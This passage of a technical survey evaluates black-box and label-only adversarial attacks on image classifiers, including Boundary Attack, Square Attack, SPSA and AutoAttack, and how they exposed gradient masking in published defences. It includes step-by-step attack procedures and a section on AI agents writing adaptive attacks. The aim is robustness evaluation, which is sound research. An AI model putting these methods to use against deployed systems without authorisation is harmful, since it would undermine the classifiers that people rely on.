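Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, introduced an attack that uses only labels. It begins with an image that the network misclassifies, however different from the original, and gradually brings it closer:

1. Draw images of pure noise until the network gives one a label other than the correct one.
2. Take a small random step sideways, which keeps the l2 distance to the original the same.
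3. If the network is still wrong, take a small step towards the original.
4. If it is still wrong after that, keep the new image. Otherwise go back to the last one that worked, and repeat from step 2.

The current image is always misclassified, so whenever the search stops, that image's distance from the original is an upper bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. If the network gives pure noise the correct label, the search can start from a photograph of another class instead.

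The attack adjusts both step sizes as it runs. Close to a flat boundary, about half of small sideways steps should land where the network is still wrong. If far fewer do, the boundary curves too much over that distance, so the attack shortens the sideways step; it lengthens the step if half or more do. It adjusts the inward step in a similar way and stops when that step is close to zero.

This also makes good use of the labels, because a query whose two possible answers are equally likely provides one bit of information, far more than a random draw that almost always misses.

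Brendel and colleagues compared the attack with gradient-based ones on ordinary networks. On CIFAR-10 its median l2 distortion was about 0.13, the same as DeepFool's and slightly below the C&W attack's 0.15. On MNIST it did worse than C&W, at 1.7 against 1.3. These results are impressive for an attack that uses only labels, but they took many queries. On an ImageNet ResNet-50 the attack averaged 1.2 million queries per image, while C&W used 16,000 queries and as many gradient computations. At that rate, 100 images would take 120 million queries, four times as many as the standard random-sampling check. A researcher testing robustness within a fixed distance limit ε can stop much earlier, as soon as the distance falls below ε.

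More queries don't always improve an attack. *RamBoAttack* (Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2021) tested targeted attacks, which have to produce a particular wrong label. For some pairs of CIFAR-10 images, the Boundary Attack and two newer label-only attacks could not get the distortion below 0.9 within 50,000 queries. In one attempt to get a picture of a car labelled "dog", even 100,000 queries brought no further progress. The starting picture made a large difference, and the better start for the Boundary Attack was the worse one for the other two.

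One approach combines gradient estimation with changes to local blocks of pixels, similar to those in Square Attack. An ordinary robustness test is easier than a targeted attack because any wrong label will do. When Brendel and colleagues repeated their untargeted attack ten times on one image, the runs ended at two different perturbations of similar size. Running the attack from several starting points and keeping the smallest distortion is still a sensible precaution.

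Brunner, Diehl and colleagues treated the attack as a sampling method and biased its sideways steps towards more promising directions, instead of drawing them from uniform noise. They favoured certain image frequencies, particular regions of the picture, and the gradients of a substitute model. An attack that combined all three biases clearly outperformed earlier label-only attacks on an ImageNet classifier.

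### What shrinks in each method

All of these searches except SPSA get finer as they go, but they shrink different things.

| Method | What shrinks | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling with a shrinking limit | Permitted distortion | A hit |
| Square Attack | Area altered by each proposal | The number of queries used |
| SPSA | Nothing in the basic version | – |
| Boundary Attack | Distance to the original | An inward step that stays misclassified |
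| Boundary Attack | Size of each step | Too few successful steps |

Square Attack suits a robustness claim at a stated ε because every query tests a perturbation within that limit. The perturbation stays close to the full size ε throughout the search, and only the changes made to it get smaller. The Boundary Attack, like random sampling with a shrinking limit, may use most of its queries on distortions larger than ε and stop before it gets down to ε. It is also poorly matched to an l∞ claim because its usual version measures l2 distance.

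*Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2022) keeps the budget fixed in a different setting, where the attacker may change only k pixels but can give them any colour. The search starts by giving k random pixels random extreme colours. Each proposal restores some of these pixels and alters the same number elsewhere, so the total altered stays at k. The search keeps the proposal if it reduces the correct class's lead, and it swaps fewer pixels as the run goes on.

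With k = 50 out of 50,176 pixels, an ordinary ImageNet VGG network misclassified 98.2% of images under Sparse-RS, a black-box attack, and 87.0% under a white-box version of PGD. Croce and colleagues attribute the gap to the constraint, because the attack must make a yes-or-no decision about changing each pixel, and gradients are poorly suited to that. Gradient masking is the usual suspicion when a black-box attack does better, but this network had no defence. Before treating such a result as a sign of masking, a researcher should therefore check that the gradient-based attack works well on an ordinary network under the same constraint.

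### A guarantee and its conditions

*Contract And Conquer* combines a shrinking search with a surrogate model. It queries the target network on about 300 images and trains the surrogate, a small network, to copy the answers. It then runs a gradient-based attack on the surrogate and tries the result, z, on the target. The search succeeds if z fools the target. Otherwise, it adds z and the target's label to the training data, retrains the surrogate and attacks again in a smaller region around z. The new region has a radius 0.99 times the distance between the last two candidates and stays within the original budget. This method shrinks the region after a failure, whereas Carlini's random-sampling procedure shrinks its limit after a success.

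The paper proves that the method finds an adversarial example within a fixed number of rounds, under three assumptions:

- The surrogate matches the target's label on every image queried so far, and its top score leads the next by more than 2m.
- None of the surrogate's scores changes by more than G per unit of l∞ distance.
- The attack on the surrogate succeeds in every round.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the target classifies z correctly. After retraining, the surrogate must also classify z correctly, with a lead of more than 2m. Its scores change too slowly for it to make a mistake within m/G of z. Once the region is smaller than that, the attack on the surrogate can't succeed, which contradicts the third assumption. The target must therefore have misclassified an earlier candidate.

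Even with this guarantee, the method does not always give an answer. If the target is robust, no adversarial example exists, so at least one of the guarantee's assumptions must fail. The paper notes that a user can check whether the surrogate fits the data and whether the attack on the surrogate succeeds. If either check fails, the run supports no conclusion about the target.

The region also shrinks slowly. Its maximum radius is multiplied by 0.99 each round, so halving it takes 69 rounds. The ImageNet experiments allowed 500 queries, and the initial training data used about 300 of them. At one query per round, the remaining 200 would reduce the maximum radius only from 0.125 to 0.017. The experiments tried candidates in batches of ten, which left fewer rounds for the region to shrink.

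In those experiments *Contract And Conquer* fooled an ImageNet vision transformer (a network that processes a picture as a sequence of patches) on all 100 test images, while Square Attack had a 26% success rate. The Square Attack result looks suspiciously low. Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*, ran Square Attack on a similar transformer at ε = 0.05 and got a 99.9% success rate, with a median of 102 queries. *Contract And Conquer* lists a budget of 32/255 for Square Attack, which is more than twice as large. The two networks had different weights, but that seems unlikely to explain so large a gap.

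### Searches that learn what to propose

Krone and colleagues' own attack, RIBA, replaces hand-designed proposals with ones it learns separately for each image. It stores an average and a spread for every number in the perturbation and draws each proposal from the distribution these define. A small second network, the critic, learns from past queries to predict how close a perturbation will bring the target to a mistake. After each query, RIBA updates the critic 40 times and the proposal distribution 120 times, using the critic's predictions in place of further queries.

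On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network at 8/255, RIBA averaged 107 queries and Square Attack 147, and both always succeeded. Krone and colleagues had tuned RIBA's settings on that same type of network and dataset, while Square Attack ran with its suggested settings, so the comparison favours RIBA. The ImageNet results were mixed:

| ImageNet network | Attack | Success rate | Average queries | Median queries |
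|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 (convolutional) | Square Attack | 99.6% | 221 | 31 |
| Inception-v3 (convolutional) | RIBA | 99.2% | 239 | 66 |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | Square Attack | 99.9% | 204 | 102 |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | RIBA | 100% | 311 | 79 |

Square Attack's median is more than three times as high on the transformer as on the convolutional network. Krone and colleagues suggest that the stripes it starts with don't work well on transformers. This is plausible because its designers chose the stripes for convolutional networks. On Inception-v3, RIBA did better than Square Attack on the hardest images, averaging 2,069 queries on its slowest 5%, compared with 2,779 on Square Attack's slowest 5%.

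*Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) gets its proposals from a diffusion model, a network that generates pictures by removing noise in stages. The attack turns the original picture into noise, then regenerates it, using the target's scores to guide the regeneration towards a wrong label.

Saving queries matters most to an attacker who pays for each one. A researcher testing their own network can run Square Attack on thousands of images at once, although the queries for each image must run one after another. At 10,000 queries a second, running 10,000 queries on each of 10,000 test images would take less than three hours. For such a researcher, RIBA's 160 updates per query could easily take more computing time than the saved queries would have.

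## Re-tests of published defences

Researchers have run gradient-free attacks on dozens of published defences, and some of the reported robustness figures fell sharply. Most of the largest drops date from 2018 to 2020. In several of these cases an ordinary gradient-based attack caused the drop, so it matters which attack produced each figure.

### Five defences from 2018

Uesato and colleagues re-tested four defences that they suspected of hiding adversarial examples, and adversarial training, which they did not suspect. For each defence, they first repeated the kind of attack used in its original paper, then ran a different one. All perturbation budgets are measured in the l∞ norm.

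| Defence | Dataset and ε | Original kind of attack | New attack | What the new attack was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75% | 10% | SPSA |
| JPEG compression | ImageNet, 2/255 | 15% | 0% | SPSA |
| High-level guided denoiser | ImageNet, 2/255 | 75% | 0% | PGD |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 2/255 | 36% | 1% | Gradient descent averaged over the randomness |
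| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 47% | 51% | SPSA |

SPSA therefore accounts for two of the four collapses. For all four, the original figure came from a transfer attack, which builds adversarial examples for a different network and tries them on the defence. The denoiser is an ordinary network placed in front of the classifier, and its gradients are usable. Its designers had attacked the classifier without the denoiser. When Uesato and colleagues ran PGD on the two together, it succeeded on every image. A black-box attack would probably have revealed this mistake too, because it queries the whole system.

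PixelDefend is an example of gradient masking. Before classifying an image, it changes each pixel value by up to 16/255 to make the image more probable according to a PixelCNN, a network that models how likely an image is. This takes many rounds of optimisation, and the gradient vanishes as it is backpropagated through them.

The 10% figure is rough. PixelDefend is so slow that Uesato and colleagues tested only 100 images, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 18%. They also used their own faster version of the defence. But the collapse is not in doubt, because Athalye and colleagues reduced PixelDefend's accuracy to 9% at almost the same ε, using a white-box attack that replaces the missing gradient with an approximation.

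These SPSA runs were not cheap. Each could last 100 rounds with a batch of 8,192, which comes to between 0.8 and 1.6 million queries per image, depending on whether the batch counts single queries or pairs. Many finished within ten rounds. Uesato and colleagues also tried smaller batches on an ImageNet ResNet-50 with no defence at all, using 100 images, ε = 2/255 and up to 300 rounds:

| Batch size | Accuracy left by SPSA | Accuracy left by ZOO, another gradient-free attack |
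|---|---|---|
| 256 | 29% | 72% |
| 512 | 21% | 69% |
| 2,048 | 2% | 43% |
| 8,192 | 0% | 10% |

The network classifies 75% of unmodified images correctly, so ZOO with a batch of 256 barely reduced its accuracy. Any defence tested with that setting would have appeared robust, but so does the undefended network. Running the black-box attack on an undefended network first is an easy way to avoid this mistake.

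Adversarial training passed the re-test with SPSA. SPSA was weaker than PGD on average, and it succeeded where PGD had failed on only two of the 1,000 images tested (0.2%).

### An MNIST network under a different norm

In 2020 Andriushchenko and colleagues compared attacks on an MNIST network trained against l∞ perturbations. Mądry and colleagues had earlier seen PGD fail on this network under l2. Each black-box attack could query the network 10,000 times per image, and the table gives the network's robust accuracy under each attack.

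| Attack | ε = 2.0 | ε = 2.5 | ε = 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, one start | 79.6% | 69.2% | 57.6% |
| PGD, 100 restarts | 59.8% | 36.0% | 12.7% |
| SignHunter (black-box) | 95.9% | 94.9% | 93.8% |
| SimBA (black-box) | 87.6% | 75.8% | 58.1% |
| Bandits (black-box) | 80.1% | 32.4% | 12.5% |
| Square Attack (black-box) | 16.7% | 2.4% | 0.6% |

At ε = 2.5, a single run of Square Attack reduced accuracy to 2.4%, compared with 36.0% for PGD with 100 restarts. The other black-box results deserve as much attention as this one, which is the one people quote, because SignHunter and SimBA were weaker than PGD at every ε. A researcher who had used either of them for the check would have wrongly concluded that the gradients were fine.

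SignHunter failed because it changes every pixel by the same amount, up or down. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so a perturbation of l2 length 2.5 spread evenly over them changes each by 2.5/√784, or 0.089. Training had made the network resistant to changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. SignHunter therefore searched only the part of the l2 ball where the network is robust, and missed the adversarial examples, which involve larger changes to fewer pixels.

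Plain random sampling would very likely have failed for the same reason. Random noise of length 2.5 also changes a typical pixel by about 0.09, and the largest change among the 784 pixels is usually around 0.3, so nearly every sample would fall in or near the region that training had protected.

Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019), in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, had attacked what appears to be the same network by another route. Their method needs the network's weights, so it is not a black-box attack, but it doesn't climb a loss in small steps as PGD does. It relies on the fact that a network built from ReLU units (which replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive ones alone) is exactly linear within each of a vast number of small regions. Within one region, finding the nearest misclassified point is a convex problem,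 which has no false optimum to get stuck in. The attack works like this:

1. Start from a misclassified point on the line between the image and a training picture of another class.
2. Pick a random point near the best adversarial example so far, and identify its linear region.
3. Solve for the nearest misclassified point in that region.
4. Keep the result if it is closer to the original image, and repeat from step 2.

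On MNIST, the attack searched up to 500 regions from each of five starting points. It reduced robust accuracy on the first 500 test images to 3.2% at ε = 2.0, so Square Attack's estimate of 16.7% at the same ε was probably still more than ten points too high. PGD left 53.6% robust accuracy even with 10,000 restarts of 40 steps, or 400,000 gradient computations per image, and the C&W attack left 64.4%.

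The gap is specific to this network. On an ordinary MNIST network at ε = 1.5, PGD with 10,000 restarts reduced accuracy to 10.6% and the new attack reduced it to 7.8%. On a network trained for l2 robustness, PGD did slightly better than the new attack at ε = 2.0, with 67.2% against 68.0%. On CIFAR-10, the C&W attack was the best on average, by a small margin. The attack by Croce and colleagues was therefore more consistent than the others rather than generally stronger. Across all their tests, it was never more than 5.0 points above the best result, while PGD with 10,000 restarts was once 50.4 points above it.

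### Two defences that yielded to restarts

During training, Clean Logit Pairing penalises differences between a network's raw scores for paired images, and Logit Squeezing penalises large raw scores. Other researchers broke both defences in 2018, but needed up to 10,000 restarts of PGD. Andriushchenko and colleagues later ran Square Attack once per image under the l∞ norm, with a limit of 20,000 queries.

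| Network | ε | PGD, one start | PGD, many restarts | Square Attack, one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Logit Pairing, MNIST | 0.3 | 62.4% | 4.1% | 6.1% |
| Logit Squeezing, MNIST | 0.3 | 70.6% | 5.0% | 2.6% |
| Clean Logit Pairing, CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 2.8% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Logit Squeezing, CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 27.0% | 1.7% | 7.2% |

"Many restarts" means 10,000 on MNIST and 100 on CIFAR-10. One run of Square Attack came close to PGD with many restarts on three of the four networks, beating it on one of those, and was 5.5 points worse on the fourth.

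The MNIST rows are the useful ones for a tester, because a single PGD run overestimated accuracy under attack by around 60 or 70 points, and one black-box run that took little compute revealed the error. The choice of attack mattered here too. SignHunter left accuracy at 62.1% and 65.7% on the two MNIST networks, barely below the figures from a single PGD run, while Bandits left it at 33.3% and 37.3%.

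Square Attack can also help test networks that nobody considers broken. With 20,000 queries and 50 restarts, it reduced the accuracy of TRADES, a well-known adversarially trained MNIST network, to 92.58% at ε = 0.3. The best white-box attack at the time had reduced it to 93.33%.

### What Square Attack adds to AutoAttack

AutoAttack offers a much larger sample. In 2020 Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 networks from 35 papers, all with the same settings. Its four parts are:

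- **APGD with cross-entropy**, a version of PGD that sets its own step size. It starts with steps of 2ε, halves them when progress slows, and then restarts from the best point so far.
- **APGD with the DLR loss**, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn.
- **FAB**, a white-box attack that looks for the nearest decision boundary, also aimed at nine classes.
- **Square Attack**, with one run of 5,000 queries.

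The DLR loss (difference of logits ratio) deals with the oversized scores that can wipe out the gradient of cross-entropy. For an image that the network still classifies correctly, it is

DLR = −(z₁ − z₂)/(z₁ − z₃),

where z₁, z₂ and z₃ are the three highest scores. Scores of 10, 5 and 0 give −0.5. Multiplying them all by 100 still gives −0.5, so scaling up the scores no longer hides anything.

AutoAttack lowered the published robust accuracy of 48 of 49 deterministic networks, 13 of them by more than ten percentage points. Croce and Hein don't report results for AutoAttack without Square Attack, but their main table lists each attack's result for 46 networks, which allows a fair estimate.

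Square Attack beat all three white-box attacks on nine of the 46 networks. Eight of these are MNIST networks, where it was between 0.6 and 5.6 points better than the best white-box attack. On ten networks, combining all four attacks gave the same result as the best white-box attack alone, so Square Attack added nothing. On the remaining 27, combining the attacks gained at most 2.2 points over the best single attack, and 0.1 points or less on 15 of them. Part of that gain came from white-box attacks succeeding on different images. Outside MNIST, Square Attack therefore hardly changed the final result once the other three had run.

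Most researchers don't start with those three attacks, though. They start with PGD on cross-entropy, and the question for a cheap check is whether it would have warned them. The table's 28 CIFAR-10 networks tested under l∞ can answer this. On nine of them, the cross-entropy attack left robust accuracy at least ten points above the combined result:

| Accuracy on unmodified images | Cross-entropy APGD | Square Attack | All four attacks | Figure in the defence's paper |
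|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80.89% | 57.07% | 49.73% | 43.48% | 55.0% |
| 89.98% | 64.42% | 59.12% | 36.64% | 60.6% |
| 90.25% | 71.40% | 66.88% | 36.45% | 68.7% |
| 91.51% | 56.64% | 61.30% | 34.22% | 57.23% |
| 92.80% | 59.09% | 64.22% | 29.35% | 58.6% |
| 92.82% | 69.62% | 66.77% | 26.93% | 66.9% |
| 93.52% | 89.48% | 35.82% | 0.00% | 31.4% |
| 81.30% | 79.67% | 47.99% | 40.22% | 43.17% |
| 79.28% | 39.99% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |

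Square Attack did better than the cross-entropy attack on seven of the nine networks and on none of the other 19. That is a good result for a check that requires no knowledge of the defence. The figures for the two networks it missed were 22 and 30 points too high.

The size of the gap, however, is almost useless for estimating how far robustness was overstated. On the network with 92.82% ordinary accuracy, accuracy under Square Attack was 2.9 points lower than under the cross-entropy attack, while the combined result was 42.7 points lower. A researcher could easily dismiss 2.9 points as noise, or simply report the lower number. Any such gap is a reason to look for a better attack, since the black-box result may also be far above the true robust accuracy.

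Square Attack does worse as a check on the papers' own figures, many of which came from better attacks than plain PGD. On its own, it gave a lower figure than the published one for 17 of the 49 networks, nine of them on MNIST. The published figures for eleven networks in the main table were more than ten points too high. Square Attack alone gave a lower figure for six of these, but for one of the six the difference was only 0.13 points.

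More queries would not have changed the MNIST results much. With 5,000 queries, Square Attack reduced accuracy to 88.56% on Mądry and colleagues' network and 92.97% on TRADES. The earlier runs, with up to a million queries per image, reduced it to 88.25% and 92.58%.

Square Attack did badly on randomised defences. Croce and Hein averaged the loss over 20 queries for each proposal and cut the run to 1,000 steps to save time. On one such CIFAR-10 defence, with perturbations of up to 8/255, Square Attack left robust accuracy at 79.32%, compared with 11.69% for the cross-entropy attack.

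The RobustBench ranking gives one combined figure per network, which does not show whether the black-box Square Attack still contributes anything on recent entries. The standard version of AutoAttack runs Square Attack last, only on images that withstood the other three attacks, and prints the robust accuracy after each stage. The drop at the final stage is what Square Attack added, and papers could report it without running further tests.

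### What a pass is worth

Alayrac, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, used unlabelled images to improve adversarial training on CIFAR-10. They reported 64.9% robust accuracy under SPSA and 61.1% under PGD, so the black-box attack was no stronger than the gradient-based one. In a later AutoAttack evaluation of a network from the same paper, accuracy was also higher under the black-box Square Attack (66.37%) than under the cross-entropy attack (60.17%), but the four attacks together reduced it to 56.03%.

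The defence is good and shows no sign of serious gradient masking. PGD still overestimated its robust accuracy by about five points, because an attack with a better loss finds more adversarial examples even when the gradients are sound. Alayrac and colleagues knew this and reported 56.30%, from a stronger attack, as their main result.

An error of five points is mild. The two CIFAR-10 networks in the table above that Square Attack missed would also have passed, with errors of 22 and 30 points.

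Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke thirteen defences from leading conferences whose creators had already tried to design attacks against them. One was ME-Net, which deletes random pixels and reconstructs the picture before classifying it. Its creators had tested it with two black-box attacks, SPSA and the Boundary Attack, and it did well against both. Croce and Hein also tested ME-Net on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, using 1,000 images. Robust accuracy fell from a published 52.8% to 26.3% with adversarial training, and from 40.8% to 18.2% without it. The cross-entropy attack, which averaged each gradient over 20 random runs of the defence, accounted for most of the drop.

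### A random-feature classifier in 2026

*Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, from November 2026, compares neural networks with kernel machines, an older family of classifiers that score an image by its similarity to the training images. The black-box attack SPSA exposed gradient masking in the Laplace random-feature classifier, the only type of model on which it beat PGD, a gradient-based attack.

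This classifier approximates a kernel machine by passing the image through tens of thousands of fixed random waves and learning only how to combine them. On KMNIST, a dataset of handwritten Japanese characters, a version with 50,000 waves gave these results under l∞:

| ε | Robust accuracy under PGD | Robust accuracy under SPSA |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.43% | 89.43% |
| 1/255 | 87.22% | 77.11% |
| 4/255 | 85.84% | 56.25% |
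| 8/255 | 84.62% | 30.12% |
| 20/255 | 81.08% | 8.55% |
| 55/255 | 59.37% | 8.04% |

The study attributes the masking to the Laplace version's wave frequencies, which are drawn from a Cauchy distribution and so include a few extremely high ones. Differentiating a wave multiplies it by its frequency, so these waves can dominate the gradient while contributing little to the score. The loss with fast ripples in the previous section has the same problem, and SPSA's finite probes reduce it in the same way. The Gaussian version also has some fast waves, but PGD can handle them. According to the study, this explanation of the masking is incomplete.

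The PGD results looked suspicious even without SPSA. The classifier kept 59.37% accuracy under PGD at a budget of 55/255, which lets every pixel change by more than a fifth of the full brightness range. A small convolutional network on the same dataset fell to 0.07% at that budget. The study rightly warns readers not to take this classifier's PGD results at face value.

For the other models, SPSA's failure to beat PGD is especially weak evidence, because it used only 16 random directions per gradient estimate (32 for one group of models). On a kernel support vector machine at 40/255, accuracy was 11.37% under PGD and 69.24% under SPSA. If misleading gradients had stopped PGD at 60%, SPSA would still have looked like the weaker attack, and the model would have passed the check with its accuracy overstated by almost 50 points. A rerun with a few thousand directions, or with Square Attack, would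 make the passes more convincing.

### Adaptive attacks and AI agents that write them

An adaptive attack is one designed for a particular defence. Uesato and colleagues tested a detector that used a PixelCNN to flag improbable images. It caught 99.7% of ordinary PGD examples while wrongly flagging 1% of unmodified images. When they changed PGD's objective to search for images that were both misclassified and probable, the detector caught none of the new examples. A standard attack on the classifier alone, black-box or not, would not have searched for probable images.

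Standard checks are appealing in large part because designing adaptive attacks takes expert time. Tramèr and colleagues found that no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences they tested, and concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

Results from AI agents now cast doubt on that conclusion. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) built *AutoAdvExBench*, a benchmark in which a language model is given the code of a published defence and has to write a working attack. Their agent broke 75% of the defences written as clean teaching exercises but only 13% of those in real research code. A stronger model broke 21% of the defences in research code. Messy code seems to have caused much of the difficulty. These figures date from early 2025, and coding agents have improved greatly since then, so the share today is probably much higher.

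Nobody has to understand a defence to run a black-box check on it. This advantage matters less if an agent can write a tailored attack in an hour, but the check should still be worth running, because when an agent's attack fails, it may be hard to tell whether the defence is strong or the agent's code has a bug. Square Attack with fixed settings gives the same test for every defence and takes very little compute. It would also be a sensible first attack for the agent to run.

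### Selection, budgets and the missing random-sampling results

These cases can't give a reliable estimate of how often a check that needs little computation catches a bad evaluation. Uesato and colleagues chose four of their five defences because they expected them to fail. Croce and Hein tested a much wider range of defences, but some researchers did not reply to their requests or could not supply a model, and those defences may differ from the rest. The figure of seven out of nine on CIFAR-10 also depends on AutoAttack having found the errors, since a network on which all four of its attacks failed counts as a correct pass.

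The attacks also had very different budgets. SPSA could use around a million queries per image on PixelDefend. In AutoAttack, Square Attack had 5,000 queries, while the cross-entropy attack had 100 gradient steps. Some of the reported gaps would shrink if PGD had more computation. On the MNIST network under l2 at ε = 2.5, increasing PGD from one start to 100 restarts cut the network's accuracy from 69.2% to 36.0%. Square Attack cut it to 2.4%, so budget alone doesn't explain that gap, but smaller gaps should be interpreted more cautiously.

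The biggest gap in the evidence is that none of these re-tests reports what plain random draws would have found, and successes by SPSA or Square Attack are a poor substitute. If an image's decision boundary is 0.189 away, as PGD found for the ImageNet panda in the earlier section, it lies 24 standard deviations out for corner noise at ε = 2/255, the size used here for the JPEG defence. The flat-boundary formula then gives a hit probability of about 10⁻¹²⁸. Unless compression amplifies the noise a great deal, random sampling would find nothing on the JPEG defence, which SPSA reduced to 0%.

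The nine CIFAR-10 networks in the table above would be good test cases for measuring this directly. The standard random-sampling check would take less than eight hours for all nine, based on the 50 minutes per network calculated earlier.

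## Tests in which the right answer is known

The re-tests of published defences could only compare attacks with one another, because nobody knows the true robust accuracy of those defences. Some experiments avoid this problem by giving the attacker so few options that a computer can try nearly all of them. In others, researchers modify the network so that every image has an adversarial example nearby, which means that any attack that finds none has missed one that exists.

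### Rotating and shifting the picture

In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) let the attacker rotate a picture by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to about 10% of its size, which is 3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10. The attacker chooses only an angle, a horizontal shift and a vertical shift. A grid of 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts has 775 combinations. Trying all of them on each of 10,000 test images would take about 13 minutes at 10,000 images a second.

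They compared the grid with two attacks that needed less computation. One tried ten random combinations and kept the worst. The other started from a single random combination and took 200 steps using the gradient of the loss with respect to the three numbers. The table shows the accuracy under each attack.

| Network | Unmodified images | 200 gradient steps | Ten random draws | Full grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
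| MNIST, ordinary | 99.31% | 79.84% | 73.32% | 26.02% |
| MNIST, adversarially trained under l∞ | 98.65% | 81.23% | 51.18% | 1.20% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 92.62% | 62.69% | 20.13% | 2.80% |
| CIFAR-10, trained on random rotations and shifts | 90.02% | 85.92% | 79.92% | 58.92% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 75.96% | 63.12% | 47.83% | 31.42% |
| ImageNet, trained on random rotations and shifts | 65.96% | 66.05% | 50.62% | 32.90% |

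Ten random draws lowered accuracy more than 200 gradient steps did on all 13 networks that Engstrom and colleagues tested. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the random draws caused about four-fifths of the accuracy drop that the grid search caused, and the gradient attack caused a third. On the last network in the table, accuracy was slightly higher under the gradient attack than on unmodified images.

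The derivatives were correct, but Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against angle and shift and found many low peaks and, on MNIST, large flat areas. An attack that climbs from one starting point usually stops on a low peak. Most of these networks had no defence, so the success of random sampling over gradients is not a sign that a defence is hiding something here. Gradients are bad at this kind of search, as they were in the earlier attack that could change only a few pixels.

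The comparison is a little unfair to the gradient attack, because it had only one starting point. Ten starts of 20 steps each would take the same amount of compute. If the attack also tested its starting points, it would include ten random draws and could hardly do worse than random sampling.

Random sampling works well here because adversarial combinations are common. For about 10% of the images that one MNIST network had classified correctly, at least a fifth of the 775 combinations in the grid fooled it. Ten random draws from the grid include a successful combination for such an image at least 89% of the time. Most vulnerable images had far fewer adversarial combinations, and if only one of the 775 works, ten draws find it about 1.3% of the time. Average accuracy also reflects this variation between images. One random combination left the ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 60.93% accuracy.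 Ten draws left it with 20.13%, but would have left less than 1% if all images were equally easy to fool.

The grid could miss an adversarial angle between two grid points. Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, checked this with a finer grid of 7,500 combinations, on networks trained to resist rotations and shifts. The largest drop in accuracy was from 68.14% with the 775-point grid to 65.69% with the finer one. The 775-point grid thus gives only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, but probably a close one. Their gradient attack was also weak, leaving one CIFAR-10 network with 89.87% accuracy, compared with 69.74% under the grid.

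These results show that a gradient attack can fail badly on a network whose gradients are correct, and that ten queries can be enough to reveal the failure. They don't carry over to ordinary pixel perturbations, where there are thousands of numbers to choose and successful queries are much rarer.

### Searching a slice of the ε-ball

A grid over all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image would have far too many points to test. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, proposed searching a thin slice of the ball instead, a method they call Subspace Grid-sweep:

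1. Choose between one and six perpendicular directions, and allow only perturbations that combine them.
2. Test every point of an evenly spaced grid in this slice that lies within ε of the image.
3. Test the same number of random points in the slice.
4. Run PGD inside the slice, from one, ten and twenty starting points.
5. Compare which images each method managed to get misclassified.

The method only works for a deterministic defence, where the network always gives the same answer at a given grid point. If the defence is randomised, a researcher can fix the random seed.

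Lucas and colleagues tried it on k-Winners-Take-All, a defence that Xiao, Zhong and Zheng designed specifically to make gradients useless (*Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, 2019). The defence keeps the k largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Suppose k is 2 and a layer's outputs are 5.00, 3.01 and 3.00. The layer passes on the 5.00 and the 3.01. If a tiny change to the picture raises the last output to 3.02, the layer passes on that one instead, and the middle output falls from 3.01 to zero. This sudden jump can set off more jumps in later layers. The gradient describes only the smooth stretch between two jumps. Xiao and colleagues were open about this, and asked whether a network's adversarial examples could be "evasive rather than eliminated".

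Tramèr and colleagues had already shown that the adversarial examples were still there. The defence's reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, under l∞ perturbations of up to 8/255, was 13.1% with ordinary training and 50.0% with adversarial training. They reduced these figures to 0% and 0.16%. When they ran PGD for 400 steps, the loss jumped up and down, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. Their successful attack estimated the average slope of the loss around the current image from 20,000 noisy copies, took a step, and repeated this 100 times, using two million noisy copies per image in total.

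Lucas and colleagues used an l2 budget of 0.5. They counted an image as vulnerable if any of their methods found an adversarial example for it, and reported the share of vulnerable images that each method found:

| Network | Grid | Random sampling | PGD, 1 start | PGD, 10 starts | PGD, 20 starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.91 |

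On the defended network, random sampling had a success rate of 0.88 and PGD with 20 starts had 0.91, so comparing only these rates would not reveal a problem. The evidence of gradient masking is that PGD missed 9% of the images that other methods had shown to be vulnerable, whereas it missed none on the undefended network.

It is less clear whether random sampling alone would have exposed the problem. Every image that PGD missed must have been found by the grid or by random sampling, but we can't tell from the published shares which method found it, so random sampling could have found some of the missing 9% or none of it.

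On at least 25% of the vulnerable images, random sampling succeeded where PGD with a single start failed (0.88 minus 0.63). But the same subtraction gives at least 7% on the undefended network, where the gradients work. Some gap is therefore normal with a single start, and the warning sign is a gap that remains after many restarts.

The results for k-Winners-Take-All also changed with the number of dimensions:

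| Dimensions | Grid values per direction | Grid | Random sampling | PGD, 1 start | PGD, 20 starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,001 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 21 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 11 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
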